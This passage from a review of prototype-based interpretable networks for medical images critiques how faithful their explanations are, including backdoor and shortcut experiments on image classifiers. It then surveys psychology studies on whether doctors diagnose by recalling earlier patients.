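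Baniecki and Biecek also showed that the highlighted region may not be what caused the diagnosis. They trained PIP-Nets to change their diagnosis whenever a small pattern appeared in a corner of the image, while keeping the explanation plausible. The most successful version for skin lesions was 87.5% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 87.6% before this training. When the pattern was present, the diagnosis changed 91% of the time. In many published examples, the boxes marking the highlighted regions lie on the lesion or the bone, and none marks the pattern. In some failed attempts, the explanation did highlight the pattern.

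This fault was deliberate, so the 91% doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces one like it. The experiment does show that the cause of an output can lie elsewhere in the image even when the box is around a lesion. Inspecting all the prototypes could not have revealed the fault either, because none of the images illustrating them contained the pattern.

A developer could avoid the problem by having the network embed each patch without access to the rest of the image. The highlighted patch would then contain everything that affected its similarity to the prototype. However, the network couldn't use a patch's surroundings to interpret it, which radiologists routinely do.

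### Does the viewer see the resemblance that the score measures?

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if two patches look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a person. Using photographs of birds, they found that this condition failed in both directions.

In their first experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues changed each pixel of a bird photograph by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, too little for people to notice. Before the change, a prototype showing a bird's head matched the head in the photograph. Afterwards it matched the stomach even more strongly, though the network still identified the species correctly. They tried this on 200 photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each, and could move at least one match to an arbitrary place in 99.5% of the photographs with one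 network and 93% with another.

Training the networks on altered images partly prevented this, lowering the success rates to 34% and 27%. But it reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. Hospitals would not accept such a loss to protect against alterations that nobody is likely to make.

The second experiment is more relevant to hospitals because it doesn't require anyone to deliberately alter a patient's scan. JPEG compression makes image files smaller and leaves faint traces that people rarely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 unchanged, a difference that could also arise if one hospital compressed its files and another didn't. They then tested the networks on photographs with the same species compressed and on the originals.

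| Underlying network | Test photographs compressed as in training | Original test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The networks had learned to use the compression as a shortcut. On compressed photographs, the display paired sensible parts of birds with sensible prototypes and gave no sign that compression mattered. When Hoffmann and colleagues used the original versions, which look almost identical, the similarities dropped sharply and different prototypes ranked highest.

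This problem has a much easier remedy, which is to compress training photographs at random, regardless of species. Networks trained this way were 76.3%, 77.7% and 76.3% accurate on the original photographs, within two percentage points of their accuracy when trained without any compression. The similarities also became steadier, though not completely steady. But a developer can only randomise a feature she already suspects, and the display gives her no reason to suspect compression.

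Hoffmann and colleagues say they don't dispute the general usefulness of prototypes. Later developers have tried to bring the network's measure of similarity closer to human judgment. PIP-Net first learns to assign the same prototypes to two altered versions of the same image. This should make it less sensitive to changes that people would ignore, at least if the training alterations include them. Yet *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, reports that users frequently encounter prototypes that don't represent a clear concept.

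People also readily find a resemblance between two pictures placed side by side. In the car experiment, a viewer can easily suppose that the network matched a black wing with a black car door because both are black. Baniecki and Biecek warn that such readings are only biased guesses about what the network learned, and that people make the same kind of guess when the prototypes are birds. The guess is easier to mistake for an observation when both pictures show birds.

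### Two chest films with the same marker

Suppose a network that detects pneumonia has a prototype from an intensive care patient's chest X-ray. Every X-ray from that ward shows a small metal marker near the shoulder. The prototype's box shows a patch of hazy lung, and the marker is outside the box but inside the area that affects the embedding. For simplicity, assume the embedding has two numbers. The first rises with the haze, and the second is 3 if the marker is present and 0 if it isn't. The prototype's embedding is (2, 3).

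With ProtoPNet's similarity formula, and ignoring ε, three new films would score as follows:

| New film | Embedding | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight haze, marker present | (1, 3) | 1 | 0.69 |
| The same film with the marker erased | (1, 0) | 10 | 0.10 |
| As hazy as the prototype, no marker | (2, 0) | 9 | 0.11 |

The patient in the last row has exactly the same haze as the prototype, but the similarity for the patient in the first row is more than six times as high. For the first patient, the screen shows two patches of slightly hazy lung side by side. The network did compute its output from this similarity, and the screen correctly shows the prototype it used and boxes the best match. But the radiologist would reasonably, though wrongly, conclude that the haze was the reason for the output.

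A prototype can expose a shortcut when the shortcut occupies its own patch of the image. If training had produced a prototype of the marker, the box would sit on the marker and the problem would be visible. Barnett and colleagues found something similar when an unmodified ProtoPNet matched medically irrelevant parts of mammograms. Bontempelli and colleagues base their method on this kind of case. They write that shortcuts, such as text on lung X-rays, appear as prototypes, and that a shortcut can influence the output only if a prototype recognises it.

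The claim about influence is correct, but the shortcut may still not be visible. In the example, a prototype responds to the marker, but the screen shows that prototype as a piece of lung. Compression is even harder to spot because its traces are spread across the whole image rather than contained in one patch. To find the cause, the developer has to erase the marker and run the network again. The similarity would then drop from 0.69 to 0.10, showing that the prototype had been responding to the marker.

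### What happened when people removed bad prototypes

When a shortcut does appear as a prototype, developers can ask people to reject it. Bontempelli and colleagues built ProtoPDebug, which shows a person each prototype with the training images it matches best. The person flags patches that look irrelevant and can also mark good ones. Further training penalises prototypes that resemble a flagged patch and rewards those that resemble a good one.

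The first test of ProtoPDebug used a planted shortcut. The training photographs of three bird species had coloured squares added, a different colour for each species, while the test photographs had none. An ordinary ProtoPNet learned to rely on the squares and did badly on the test. ProtoPDebug needed only one flagged example of each square to do as well as a network trained without any squares. IAIA-BL's method, which penalises matches outside regions that an expert has marked, did not reach that level even with marks on every training image. An expert has to mark regions image by image, whereas flagging one square penalises matches to similar squares in every image.

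The later version of *Concept-level Debugging* includes a test with real users and natural shortcuts. Groups of ten laypeople judged whether patches showed part of a bird or only background, and the program treated a patch as a shortcut if 80% of them said background. They took about six seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time. The network had learned prototypes that showed branches for two species and the sky for another. After it unlearned these, it learned one that showed the sea for a fourth, which the users also rejected. They accepted all the prototypes after two rounds of correction. The F1 score, averaged over the species, rose from 0.56 to 0.69.

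A person can tell a bird from a branch in six seconds, but judging whether a patch of lung is medically relevant would take more knowledge. The medical experiment in the same paper doesn't settle whether clinicians could do it, because the researchers ran the experiment in their own laboratory. They trained a network to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays from collections with known shortcuts, including marks on the films. After four rounds of reviewing prototypes, the network's F1 on X-rays from other collections had risen from 0.26 to 0.54.

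That is a large improvement, but still not a good result. The test set contained 597 X-rays with COVID-19 and 1,147 without. If the reported F1 refers to the COVID-19 class, a program that labeled every X-ray positive would have scored 0.51. Either the network still relied on shortcuts that the researchers couldn't see, or, once they had removed the visible ones, it learned little about the disease.

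Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues (2022), in *But that's not why*, examined all 2,000 prototypes of a ProtoPNet for birds. On average, 206 of them had no overlap with a bird. Only 1,077 had at least three quarters of their area on one. The study compared two ways of dealing with the 206:

| Version | Accuracy | Prototypes entirely off the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 77.8% | 206 |
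| Background prototypes switched off | 77.6% | 0 in use |
| Background prototypes retrained | 74.9% | 0 |

Retraining raised the number of prototypes mostly on a bird to 1,583. It took five rounds and about 350 clicks, because some prototypes moved from one piece of background to another. However, the clicks were simulated by a program that used outlines of the birds to reject prototypes, so the study didn't test whether people would have made the same choices.

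Switching off a tenth of the prototypes reduced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The network may not have needed the background, but many background prototypes had carried substantial weights, so the remaining prototypes may have supplied the same information. A prototype whose box lies on a bird's wing can still respond to the water around it. Comparing the box with the bird's outline wouldn't reveal this, because it shows only where the box is.

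### Tests with a known answer

Real scans rarely come with a record of why the diagnosis is correct. In *FunnyNodules*, Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2026) therefore created artificial images of lung nodules, small round growths that may be cancerous. A program draws each nodule from six attributes: roundness, spikiness, sharpness of the edge, size, brightness, and whether it has an internal structure. A fixed rule turns these into a malignancy score from 1 to 5. The researchers can change one attribute, keep everything else the same, and compare the effect on the model with the effect the rule prescribes.

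In a test of two prototype networks, Proto-Caps and HierViT, each network displayed one training image per attribute for every new image, such as a nodule with similar spikes. The displayed image had the right value for the attribute 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the attribute and the network. This measure is lenient. For every attribute except internal structure, a value counts as right if it is at most one step off on a five-point scale, so a network that always displayed a nodule rated 3 would be right for every nodule rated 2, 3 or 4.

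A second measure comes closer to testing faithfulness. Gallée and colleagues computed the malignancy score from the displayed prototypes instead of the new image. The score was correct 98.8% of the time for Proto-Caps and 97.7% for HierViT, compared with 100% and 99.7% when the networks used the image. The prototypes therefore contain nearly all the information needed for the score, at least for these simple drawings.

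The networks still got part of the rule wrong. Whether roundness raises or lowers the malignancy score depends on whether the nodule has an internal structure, and the tested models captured the effect of roundness only for nodules without one. HierViT also exaggerated the effect of spikes, with its score rising by 1.63 on average from the smoothest to the spikiest nodule, compared with 1.4 under the true rule. A doctor who saw correctly matched round and spiky prototypes would not learn of either error, because prototypes show which attributes the network detected but not how those attributes affected the score.

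Gallée and colleagues compared HierViT's heat maps with the true location of each attribute. The maps mostly showed the nodule's general outline, whichever attribute they were meant to explain. This is weaker evidence than the figures for the prototypes because the researchers compared only a few examples by eye.

They warn that results on drawings do not transfer directly to real scans. On real mammograms, researchers can at least check whether prototypes match abnormalities that experts have marked. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) compared three networks in this way. PIP-Net had fewer prototypes than the others and did best on several measures, but in one run only 16 of its 48 prototypes were relevant to the marked abnormalities. Those 16 covered ten types of abnormality.

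Schlinge and colleagues use 22 measures, 13 of them new, to compare ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and a third network, ProtoPool. One of their four datasets shows animals against different backgrounds in the training and test images, which tests whether prototypes stay on the animal. So many measures are needed because a prototype can be in the right place, stay there when the image changes slightly, and still respond to the wrong feature. Schlinge and colleagues conclude from earlier user studies that such models are not yet reliable enough for AI-assisted decisions.

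### Do built-in and post hoc explanations differ in kind?

The philosopher Thomas Grote asks whether explanations built into a model differ in kind from those added afterwards. Baniecki and Biecek come close to saying they don't. They regard prototypes as a useful way to visualise a network after the fact, as one might with any other model, and see no stronger guarantee that a prototype network is correct.

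Unlike a nearest case, which may look similar on screen, a prototype is part of the calculation, so anyone can work out in advance how deleting it would change the score.

To show a doctor what a prototype stands for, a program turns a list of numbers into a box on an old scan. That procedure plays no part in the prediction, so the box is post hoc by the usual definition. A prototype explanation therefore combines a sum built into the model with post hoc labels for the sum's terms. The sum is exact, but doctors mostly rely on the labels, which can be wrong in the same ways as a heat map or a display of nearest cases.

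It is more useful to ask which statements about a particular system are true by design and which someone has tested. If the system reports that a prototype added 1.10 to the malignant score, that is true by design and needs no experiment. A developer would have to test the claim that it did so because both masses have spiky outlines, just as with any other network, by smoothing the outline, leaving the rest of the image alone and checking whether the score falls.

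## Whether doctors diagnose by recalling similar patients

Psychologists can choose which patients a doctor sees first and then check whether those patients affect later diagnoses. They can't edit a doctor's memory the way a developer can edit one feature of a scan and rerun a network to find out what it responds to. Many of the experiments on doctors come from a group around Geoffrey Norman and Lee Brooks at McMaster University in Canada, and test whether doctors work like the physician in Aamodt and Plaza's survey, who diagnosed a patient by recalling another from two weeks earlier.

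### Three accounts of what a doctor remembers

Suppose a dermatologist has treated ten patients with psoriasis. Nine had scaly patches on their elbows, and the tenth had a smooth red patch in the armpit. Psychologists disagree about what she remembers of these patients, and so about how she will recognise psoriasis in an eleventh.

A dermatologist may keep a mental prototype of each disease, an abstract summary of its typical features. Papa and Li (2015), in *Evidence of the preferential use of disease prototypes over case exemplars*, describe a prototype as an average that includes roughly how often each sign occurs, such as one in 90% of patients with the disease and another in 60%. Her prototype of psoriasis would be a scaly patch on the elbow. She would diagnose a new patient with the disease whose prototype the patient most resembles, so she should do better with typical patients than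 with unusual ones.

In research on everyday categories, people agree faster that a robin is a bird than that an ostrich is. Bordage and Zacks applied this research to medicine in 1984. As Young (2009) recounts in *Familiarity of Context and Features in a Medical Diagnosis Task*, they asked students to rate how typical various diseases were of the organ system each one affects. The students' ratings agreed moderately well, and when the students recalled diseases, they named the typical ones first.

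Alternatively, the dermatologist may keep ten exemplars, each the memory of one patient, and give a new patient the diagnosis of the most similar remembered patient. If the eleventh patient has a smooth patch in the armpit, she should recognise it because of the tenth patient, while a colleague who has seen the disease only on elbows should struggle. Exemplars also contain details irrelevant to the disease, such as the patient's age and job. If doctors diagnose from exemplars, those details should sometimes affect the diagnosis.

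An illness script is a clinician's organised knowledge of who gets a disease, what goes wrong in the body and how it shows. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, credit the concept to Feltovich and Barrows, and cite later work by Schmidt, Norman and Boshuizen (1990) on how experts store such knowledge. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015), in *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, give the example of a young woman who comes in clutching the left side of her head. Her age, her sex and the one-sided pain bring the doctor's migraine script to mind, so he expects a severe, throbbing headache and sensitivity to light. If he finds these, he may assume without asking that sleep relieves the pain. If he finds a fever, which doesn't fit migraine, his script for a brain abscess also comes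 to mind, and he slows down to decide between them.

The script account predicts which questions a doctor asks, which answers she takes for granted and which findings surprise her. It conflicts less clearly with the exemplar account than the prototype account does, because Lubarsky and colleagues include specific examples of a disease in the script for that disease. Schmidt and Mamede think doctors probably hold several of these kinds of knowledge and use each when they need it.

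The term "prototype" in prototype networks is misleading here, because a network's prototype usually comes from one real patient's scan and so is closer to an exemplar than to a mental prototype. A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses only the closest case matches Papa and Li's description of exemplar reasoning almost exactly.

### Why typical cases don't settle the matter

Doctors and students diagnose typical cases more accurately than atypical ones. Both mental prototypes and memories of individual patients (exemplars) can explain this. Exemplars can explain it because most patients with a disease look roughly typical, so a doctor remembers more patients who resemble a typical new one.

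To distinguish between the two explanations, Papa and Li had 117 first-year medical students diagnose 27 written cases of acute chest pain before and after training. A disease with ten characteristic findings can appear in more than 600 combinations of five or more of them, so a beginner will rarely have seen the same combination twice. Papa and Li reasoned that if the students relied on exemplars, typical cases should have little or no advantage. But accuracy was highest for the most typical cases and lowest for the least typical, both before and after training.

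That result fits prototype theory well, particularly before the training, when the students had few patients to remember. But it counts against exemplar theory only if remembered cases must repeat, or nearly repeat, the new combination to help. If partial resemblance also helps, a typical case can partly match many remembered cases without exactly matching any, and exemplar theory predicts the same advantage. A better test keeps the diagnosis the same and varies how closely the earlier patient resembles the new one.

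### Analytic and non-analytic reasoning

*Influence of Familiar Features on Diagnosis* (Dore, Brooks and colleagues, 2012) defines analytic reasoning as explicitly considering features, and non-analytic reasoning as unconsciously matching a new case as a whole to earlier ones. A doctor reasons analytically when she counts how many criteria on a list a patient's symptoms meet, and non-analytically when a rash simply looks like shingles to her. Schmidt and Mamede describe a common division of labour in which fast, effortless reasoning suggests a diagnosis and slow, deliberate reasoning checks it.

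Researchers disagree about which kinds of memory go with which kind of reasoning. Papa and Li place both prototypes and exemplars in the fast system. Young lists illness scripts among the knowledge that doctors consult consciously, whereas Lubarsky and colleagues say that doctors usually activate scripts without being aware of it. A quick diagnosis therefore doesn't show that the doctor matched the patient to a remembered one. If the matching is unconscious, asking doctors whether they thought of an earlier patient won't reveal it.

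### Earlier skin cases

*Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task* (Brooks, Norman and Allen, 1991) tested whether similarity to a specific earlier case affects diagnosis, which typicality can't show. In three experiments, residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) and general practitioners first saw a set of skin disorders and later diagnosed new cases. Some of the new cases looked like an earlier case with the same diagnosis, while others had the same diagnosis as an earlier case but looked different.

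The earlier cases helped the doctors more with similar new cases than with dissimilar ones. If the earlier cases had only reminded them of the disease's name or the general idea of it, they should have helped equally with both. The doctors also chose from a list that always included the correct diagnosis, so failing to think of its name can't explain why they did worse on the dissimilar cases.

The advantage remained when the test came two weeks after the first case, so it doesn't depend on having just seen the earlier picture. Brooks and colleagues asked doctors for a quick first impression in some conditions, and in others had them argue for given alternatives before choosing. Similarity had much the same effect either way, which suggests that deliberate analysis doesn't remove the influence of an earlier case.

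Norman and Brooks (1997), in *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning*, put the contribution of specific similarity at about 30% of diagnosis in dermatology. The figure comes from experiments, presumably ones like those of 1991, in which the researchers made sure that a similar case was already in memory. It therefore doesn't measure the share of consultations in which a dermatologist recalls a patient, because in an ordinary clinic a doctor may have seen no closely matching patient before, or dozens.

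Norman and Brooks also found that about 40% of errors among residents, general practitioners and dermatologists were on typical slides. They take this as support for their view, since doctors who relied on prototypes or textbook rules should make most of their errors on atypical cases. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the slides were typical. If half were, a 40% share of the errors would still mean that typical cases were somewhat easier. They also report that experts in dermatology predicted only 11% to 60% of their colleagues' errors. Doctors who learned from different patients would make different mistakes, but so would doctors who used illness scripts, which Lubarsky and colleagues also expect to differ from one doctor to the next.

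In *Coordination of Analytic and Similarity-Based Processing Strategies and Expertise in Dermatological Diagnosis*, Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2001) tested whether people can choose to rely on similarity. Twelve preclinical medical students saw training cases and then diagnosed new ones, some of which were similar to the training cases. The students did better when they used a similarity-based strategy, especially on atypical cases, while residents did better when they used an analytic one.

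The exemplar account predicts the gain on atypical cases, as with the patch in the armpit. The contrast with residents is harder to interpret. Residents may already match new cases to old ones without trying, so that only an instruction to analyse adds anything. Twelve students are also too few to detect anything but a large effect.

### A single earlier ECG

Earlier cases can also mislead doctors. In *Influence of a Single Example on Subsequent Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999) gave 41 medical students and 27 family medicine residents a teaching session on ECGs, each shown with a short patient description. In the test that followed, some new ECGs came with a description similar to one from the session, but the correct diagnosis was different. According to Young, the matched patients, such as a 52-year-old banker, had nearly identical ages and jobs.

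The residents diagnosed 46% of the ECGs correctly when they had not seen a similar description before, and 23% when they had. The students did equally well in both conditions. Hatala and colleagues conclude that the earlier descriptions influenced the residents' readings.

A banker's age and job, like the lead letter on the mammograms, made two cases similar without making them medically similar. The residents' recall evidently didn't follow Aamodt and Plaza's rule that important symptoms should prompt the memory of a past case.

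Young raises the possible objection that a 52-year-old banker fits a popular stereotype of the heart patient, so the residents might have responded to the stereotype instead of the earlier case. A patient's description can change how doctors read an ECG even without an earlier case. In *Impact of a clinical scenario on accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation*, students, residents and cardiologists read ten ECGs, and a history that pointed to the correct diagnosis improved accuracy by 4% to 12%. But a stereotype alone would not explain why residents who had seen a similar description did so much worse than those who had not.

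### Familiar wording and irrelevant details

Young wanted to use patients who fitted no stereotype and to know every case her participants had already seen. She therefore taught psychology undergraduates four simplified psychiatric disorders, each with four symptoms. The students had to pass a test on which symptoms belonged to which disorder, then practised on 12 written cases with feedback. They then saw 12 test cases, each with two symptoms of one disorder and two of another, and divided 100% among the four disorders. A student who followed only the rules should have given equal shares to the two disorders whose symptoms were present.

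*Found in translation*, published by Young and her supervisors in 2007, reports the first experiment. Students saw the two symptoms of one disorder in wording from the practice cases and the two symptoms of the other in new wording. The 12 students tested immediately gave the disorder with the familiar wording 52% on average, and the other 41%. Another 12, tested a day later, gave 51% and 38%. Failure to recognise the newly worded symptoms does not fully explain the difference, because ten of the 24 students translated nearly every symptom into the correct term from the rules and still favoured the disorder with the familiar wording by 51% to 42%.

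These students applied a rule and relied on similarity at the same time. They matched single symptoms to symptoms they had read before, without needing the whole patient to be similar. Young therefore argues that the line between analytic and non-analytic reasoning is less clear than earlier work suggested. Another group of students still preferred familiar wording when they were encouraged to count the symptoms.

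In another experiment, all the symptoms in the test cases were new, but the patients' personal details resembled those of patients the students had seen in practice. A student who had practised on Allen, a 65-year-old accountant near retirement who cares for his wife with Alzheimer's disease, might be tested on Albert, a 64-year-old retired financial consultant who cares for his sister with Parkinson's. These details don't help determine whether Albert has schizophrenia or obsessive-compulsive disorder, yet the 36 students assigned 52.6% to the disorder of the patient he resembled and 38.9% to the alternative. Students tested after a week showed a larger preference, although they still remembered about 88% of the symptoms in the rules. Young, Brooks and Norman (2011) present the results as support for a model based on remembered instances.

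When the students listed the relevant symptoms, they also named slightly more for the disorder that the familiar details favoured, 1.87 out of two compared with 1.72. This suggests that familiar details can affect which symptoms a person gives as reasons. Such a list would be an unfaithful explanation in the sense used for networks, because although every symptom on it is in the case, it leaves out the resemblance to Allen, which also affected the diagnosis.

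It is unclear how far these results apply to doctors. The students had learned about each disorder almost entirely from three practice patients, so even an average of those patients might retain one person's age or family. A psychiatrist can draw on hundreds of patients. Small influences are also easier to detect in evenly balanced cases. A familiar detail that changes the diagnosis in such a case may have no effect when a patient has four symptoms of one disorder and none of another.

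### Emergency doctors and the matched case

Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of prior experience on diagnostic reasoning*, used a similar design with people who had medical training: medical students who had not yet started clinical placements, residents in their first or second year of emergency medicine, and experienced emergency physicians. The abstract gives 32 students, 39 residents and 40 staff physicians, but the methods section gives 32, 34 and 35.

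Each participant first read a set of written cases and confirmed or rejected the diagnosis supplied with each. They then diagnosed new cases, each with five findings that pointed to one disease (A) and five that pointed to another (B), such as pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). Ten emergency physicians who took no other part in the study had rated the cases to check that they pointed equally to both diseases.

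The earlier case showed disease A in a patient with the same seven personal characteristics as the new patient, disease B in such a patient, or disease A in a patient who shared none of those characteristics. Some new cases had no related earlier case. If specific similarity matters, participants should choose A most often after seeing A in a similar patient.

| Earlier case | Participants' answers naming disease A |
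|---|---|
| Disease A, similar patient | 36% |
| Disease B, similar patient | 36% |
| Disease A, dissimilar patient | 44% |
| No related case | 47% |

Participants chose disease A no more often after a similar patient with A than after a similar patient with B, and they chose it most often when there had been no related case. Monteiro and colleagues report no significant effect of the earlier case on these choices. Some of their printed statistics can't be right, since they give an F of 7.28 with a p of 0.28, and an F that large with so many observations would normally mean a p below 0.001. Even if the F is correct and the differences are real, they run against the exemplar prediction, because participants chose A less often after a similar patient with A than after no related case.

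Monteiro and colleagues then rescored the answers, accepting either A or B. Residents and staff were right 98% of the time, and the earlier cases changed their scores by at most three percentage points. Students averaged 85%. They scored 73% without a related case and between 84% and 94% with one, doing best after a case of disease A in a dissimilar patient.

An earlier case helped the students, but it didn't help more when it resembled the new patient. Monteiro and colleagues suggest this was category priming, in which reading about one disease brings to mind related knowledge, including other diseases that doctors often consider with it. A student who has just read about pneumonia may find it easier to think of a clot in the lung. This explanation came after the results, so it needs testing in a new study. Brooks and colleagues ruled out this pattern for skin disorders, where similar cases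 helped more than dissimilar ones with the same diagnosis.

### Recently seen cases and availability bias

Availability bias is the tendency to judge something more likely because examples of it come easily to mind. A doctor who saw a case of meningitis yesterday may suspect it too readily today. Mamede and colleagues studied this bias among internal medicine residents in 2010. According to Monteiro and colleagues, most studies that report harm, including that one, use earlier cases that resemble the new one but have a different diagnosis, so the earlier case leads to errors.

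Hatala's ECG experiment used the same design, but in the skin experiments the similar earlier case had the correct diagnosis, and it helped. The opposite results may come from the same process. Whether recalling a similar patient helps a doctor depends on how often patients who look alike in her practice have the same disease. An experimenter can set that rate at 0% or 100%, so these studies can't show whether the habit does more good than harm in a clinic.

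Availability bias isn't strong evidence that doctors remember individual patients either. Monteiro and colleagues point out that Mamede's group defined availability broadly, so an earlier case could increase the availability of any diagnosis that was plausible for the new patient. It could do this by reminding the doctor of the disease, without the doctor recalling the patient who had it. Monteiro and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Schmidt, Mamede and others, which found that media information about a disease can cause doctors to misdiagnose similar-looking cases, so doctors can make this error without having met a patient with the disease.

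### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | Material | Participants | Effect of a similar earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks and colleagues | Skin disorders | Residents and general practitioners | Helped more than a dissimilar case with the same diagnosis |
| Kulatunga-Moruzi and colleagues | Skin disorders | 12 students | Helped when students relied on similarity, especially on atypical cases |
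| Hatala and colleagues | ECGs with patient descriptions | 41 students, 27 residents | Halved residents' accuracy, no effect on students |
| Young, familiar wording | Written psychiatric cases | 24 psychology students, 12 of them tested a day later | 52% against 41% for the alternative at once, 51% against 38% a day later |
| Young, familiar patient | Written psychiatric cases | 36 psychology students | 52.6% against 38.9% for the alternative |
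| Monteiro and colleagues | Written emergency cases | 101 or 111 students, residents and staff | None from specific similarity |

The delay between the earlier cases and the test does not explain the disagreement. The effect on skin diagnosis lasted two weeks, and the effect of a familiar patient lasted one week. Monteiro's participants went on to the test cases after finishing the first set, when their memories of it should have been strongest.

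Expertise doesn't explain it in any simple way either. The similar ECG description affected residents but not students, while Monteiro and colleagues found an effect of earlier cases only in students. They suggest that a doctor who remembers many patients is less affected by any one of them, and say that this is compatible with the exemplar account. It is, but before the experiment they had written that experts who relied on exemplars might show a stronger effect than novices. If the account is compatible with both a stronger effect and no effect, the result for the experienced doctors isn't evidence for or against it. The suggestion also doesn't explain why residents and general practitioners benefited from single earlier cases in dermatology.

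Monteiro and colleagues also mention a ceiling effect, since residents and staff could hardly improve on 98%. This is a fair point about the second scoring, which accepted either disease, but it does not apply to the first. Doctors who had both pneumonia and a blood clot in mind still had to write down one, and answers were split fairly evenly, so the earlier case could have swayed many of them. Each participant diagnosed two cases after each kind of earlier case, giving at least 200 answers per row of the results. A shift as large as the 23 points in the ECG experiment would almost certainly have shown up, although a shift of five points could have gone unnoticed.

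The type of material is a better explanation. The clearest effects on doctors come from skin disorders and ECGs, where doctors have to identify a feature before they can use it as evidence. A remembered case can help them identify it or mislead them. In radiology, Norman and Brooks found that doctors reported about 50% more abnormal features, on both normal and abnormal films, when a film came with a standard history suggesting disease. The study tested the effect of a history, not an earlier patient, but it shows how far expectations can change what a doctor sees in an image.

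Monteiro's cases left little to interpret, because the researchers wrote the findings to be clear and included the same number for each disease. A doctor who reads five plain findings for each of two diseases can see that the evidence is evenly balanced. The researchers acknowledge that this design may have eliminated the effect they were looking for.

Young's experiments found effects with written cases too, so the difference isn't simply between pictures and text. But her cases gave symptoms in patients' own words, which students had to interpret. They had to work out, for example, that a woman who works 80 hours a week with only short naps has a decreased need for sleep, and this was easier to accept if they had met the description before. The irrelevant details about Allen and Albert don't fit this explanation as well, since they required no interpretation. Their effect may depend more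 on inexperience, because the students had almost no other patients to think of.

Most plausibly, a similar earlier case has the most influence when the findings are hard to interpret and the doctor has few other cases or little knowledge to draw on. Hatala's residents fit this description, since they got fewer than half the ECGs right even without a misleading case. No experiment here has tested this explanation directly. A direct test would require the same doctors to diagnose the same patients twice, once from images and once from clear written descriptions, after seeing the same earlier cases each time.

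### Where remembered patients matter in a diagnosis

The evidence that specific earlier cases influence diagnosis is strongest when doctors recognize visual patterns. When a general practitioner diagnoses a rash, a particular rash she has seen before probably affects her judgment, even if she saw it weeks ago and even if she thinks the diagnosis over. Radiologists do similar work when they judge the outline of a mass, but the experiments on the effect of earlier cases did not include mammograms.

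Exemplars probably also help to produce a doctor's first ideas about a patient, which matter a great deal. In a 1982 study of general practice that Monteiro and colleagues cite, clinicians who thought of the correct diagnosis in the first few minutes got the final diagnosis right 95% of the time, compared with 20% for those who did not. Some of that gap must be due to easy patients, whose disease is quick to think of and simple to confirm. A first idea can also come from a prototype, a script or a newspaper article instead of a remembered patient.

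Much less evidence supports the view that doctors settle a diagnosis by recalling one patient. Once the findings are clear, experienced emergency physicians seem to use general knowledge of diseases, and a single recent case has no detectable effect on which disease they choose. Doctors also need to understand how diseases work to know that a fever counts against migraine, or which findings to look for next. Similarly, Koton's program needed a causal model to decide whether Mary's case applied to Oprah.

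Doctors in these experiments are also mostly unaware that they are being reminded of an earlier patient. When this happens, they don't choose the earlier patient or judge whether the resemblance is medically relevant, as they could when deliberately comparing a patient with a paradigm case, a clear and agreed instance of a diagnosis. The banker's age and job influenced the residents who read the ECGs, and they had no display that could show them this. Showing a past case on a screen at least lets the doctor examine the resemblance.

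## Whether the model's comparison is an analogy to a paradigm case

Developers of case-based models often promote them by comparing them to the way doctors reason. Barnett and colleagues say their network for breast masses, IAIA-BL, includes "an explicit reasoning system that resembles that of a practicing radiologist". Moghaddass and Rudin set out in *Bayesian Patchworks* (2018) to "mimic the type of logical thinking that physicians use when considering past cases". Bektaş and Gönen write in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) that prototype-based explanation "resonates with clinicians, who often recall prototypical cases", but they cite no study for this.

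The argument behind these claims runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors diagnose patients by comparing them with cases they know.
2. The model scores a scan by comparing it with stored cases.
3. The two comparisons are of the same kind.
4. So the model's explanation fits clinical reasoning, and a clinician can check it.

Barnett and colleagues want radiologists to check IAIA-BL's output for plausibility and overrule it when necessary. They also expect a model that reasons like a radiologist to work better on new patients, be easier to troubleshoot, and be useful to doctors even when its prediction is wrong.

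Moghaddass and Rudin support the first premise by noting that medical schools teach with cases, which they attribute to how human minds work. But teachers could have other reasons for using cases, such as holding students' attention. The experiments on doctors' memory are better evidence, but mostly for matching that doctors do without noticing.

This is a problem for the argument, because doctors can't check a comparison they don't know they are making. The residents who misread ECGs because of a banker's age and job were also comparing cases, and a model shouldn't compare cases that way. The conclusion holds only if the comparison is deliberate, so that a doctor can state what two patients share and defend the inference against objections. Philosophers call this an argument by analogy.

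### What an argument by analogy needs

Suppose a new patient, Helen, has a spiky mass. The case library includes the case of Ruth, whose mass looked the same and turned out to be cancer. A radiologist reasoning by analogy infers from this similarity that Helen's mass is also cancer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sorts the facts in an argument from analogy using John Maynard Keynes's terms and the philosopher Mary Hesse's two-column layout. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, the negative analogy is the set of known differences, and the neutral analogy is the set of facts about the past case that may or may not have a match in the new one.

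| | Ruth, past patient | Helen, new patient |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Dense mass with a spiky outline | Dense mass with a spiky outline |
| Negative analogy | No breast surgery | Surgeon removed a benign lump from the same spot two years ago |
| Neutral analogy | Mass absent from the previous year's film | Nobody has fetched the earlier films |
| Inference | Cancer | Cancer? |

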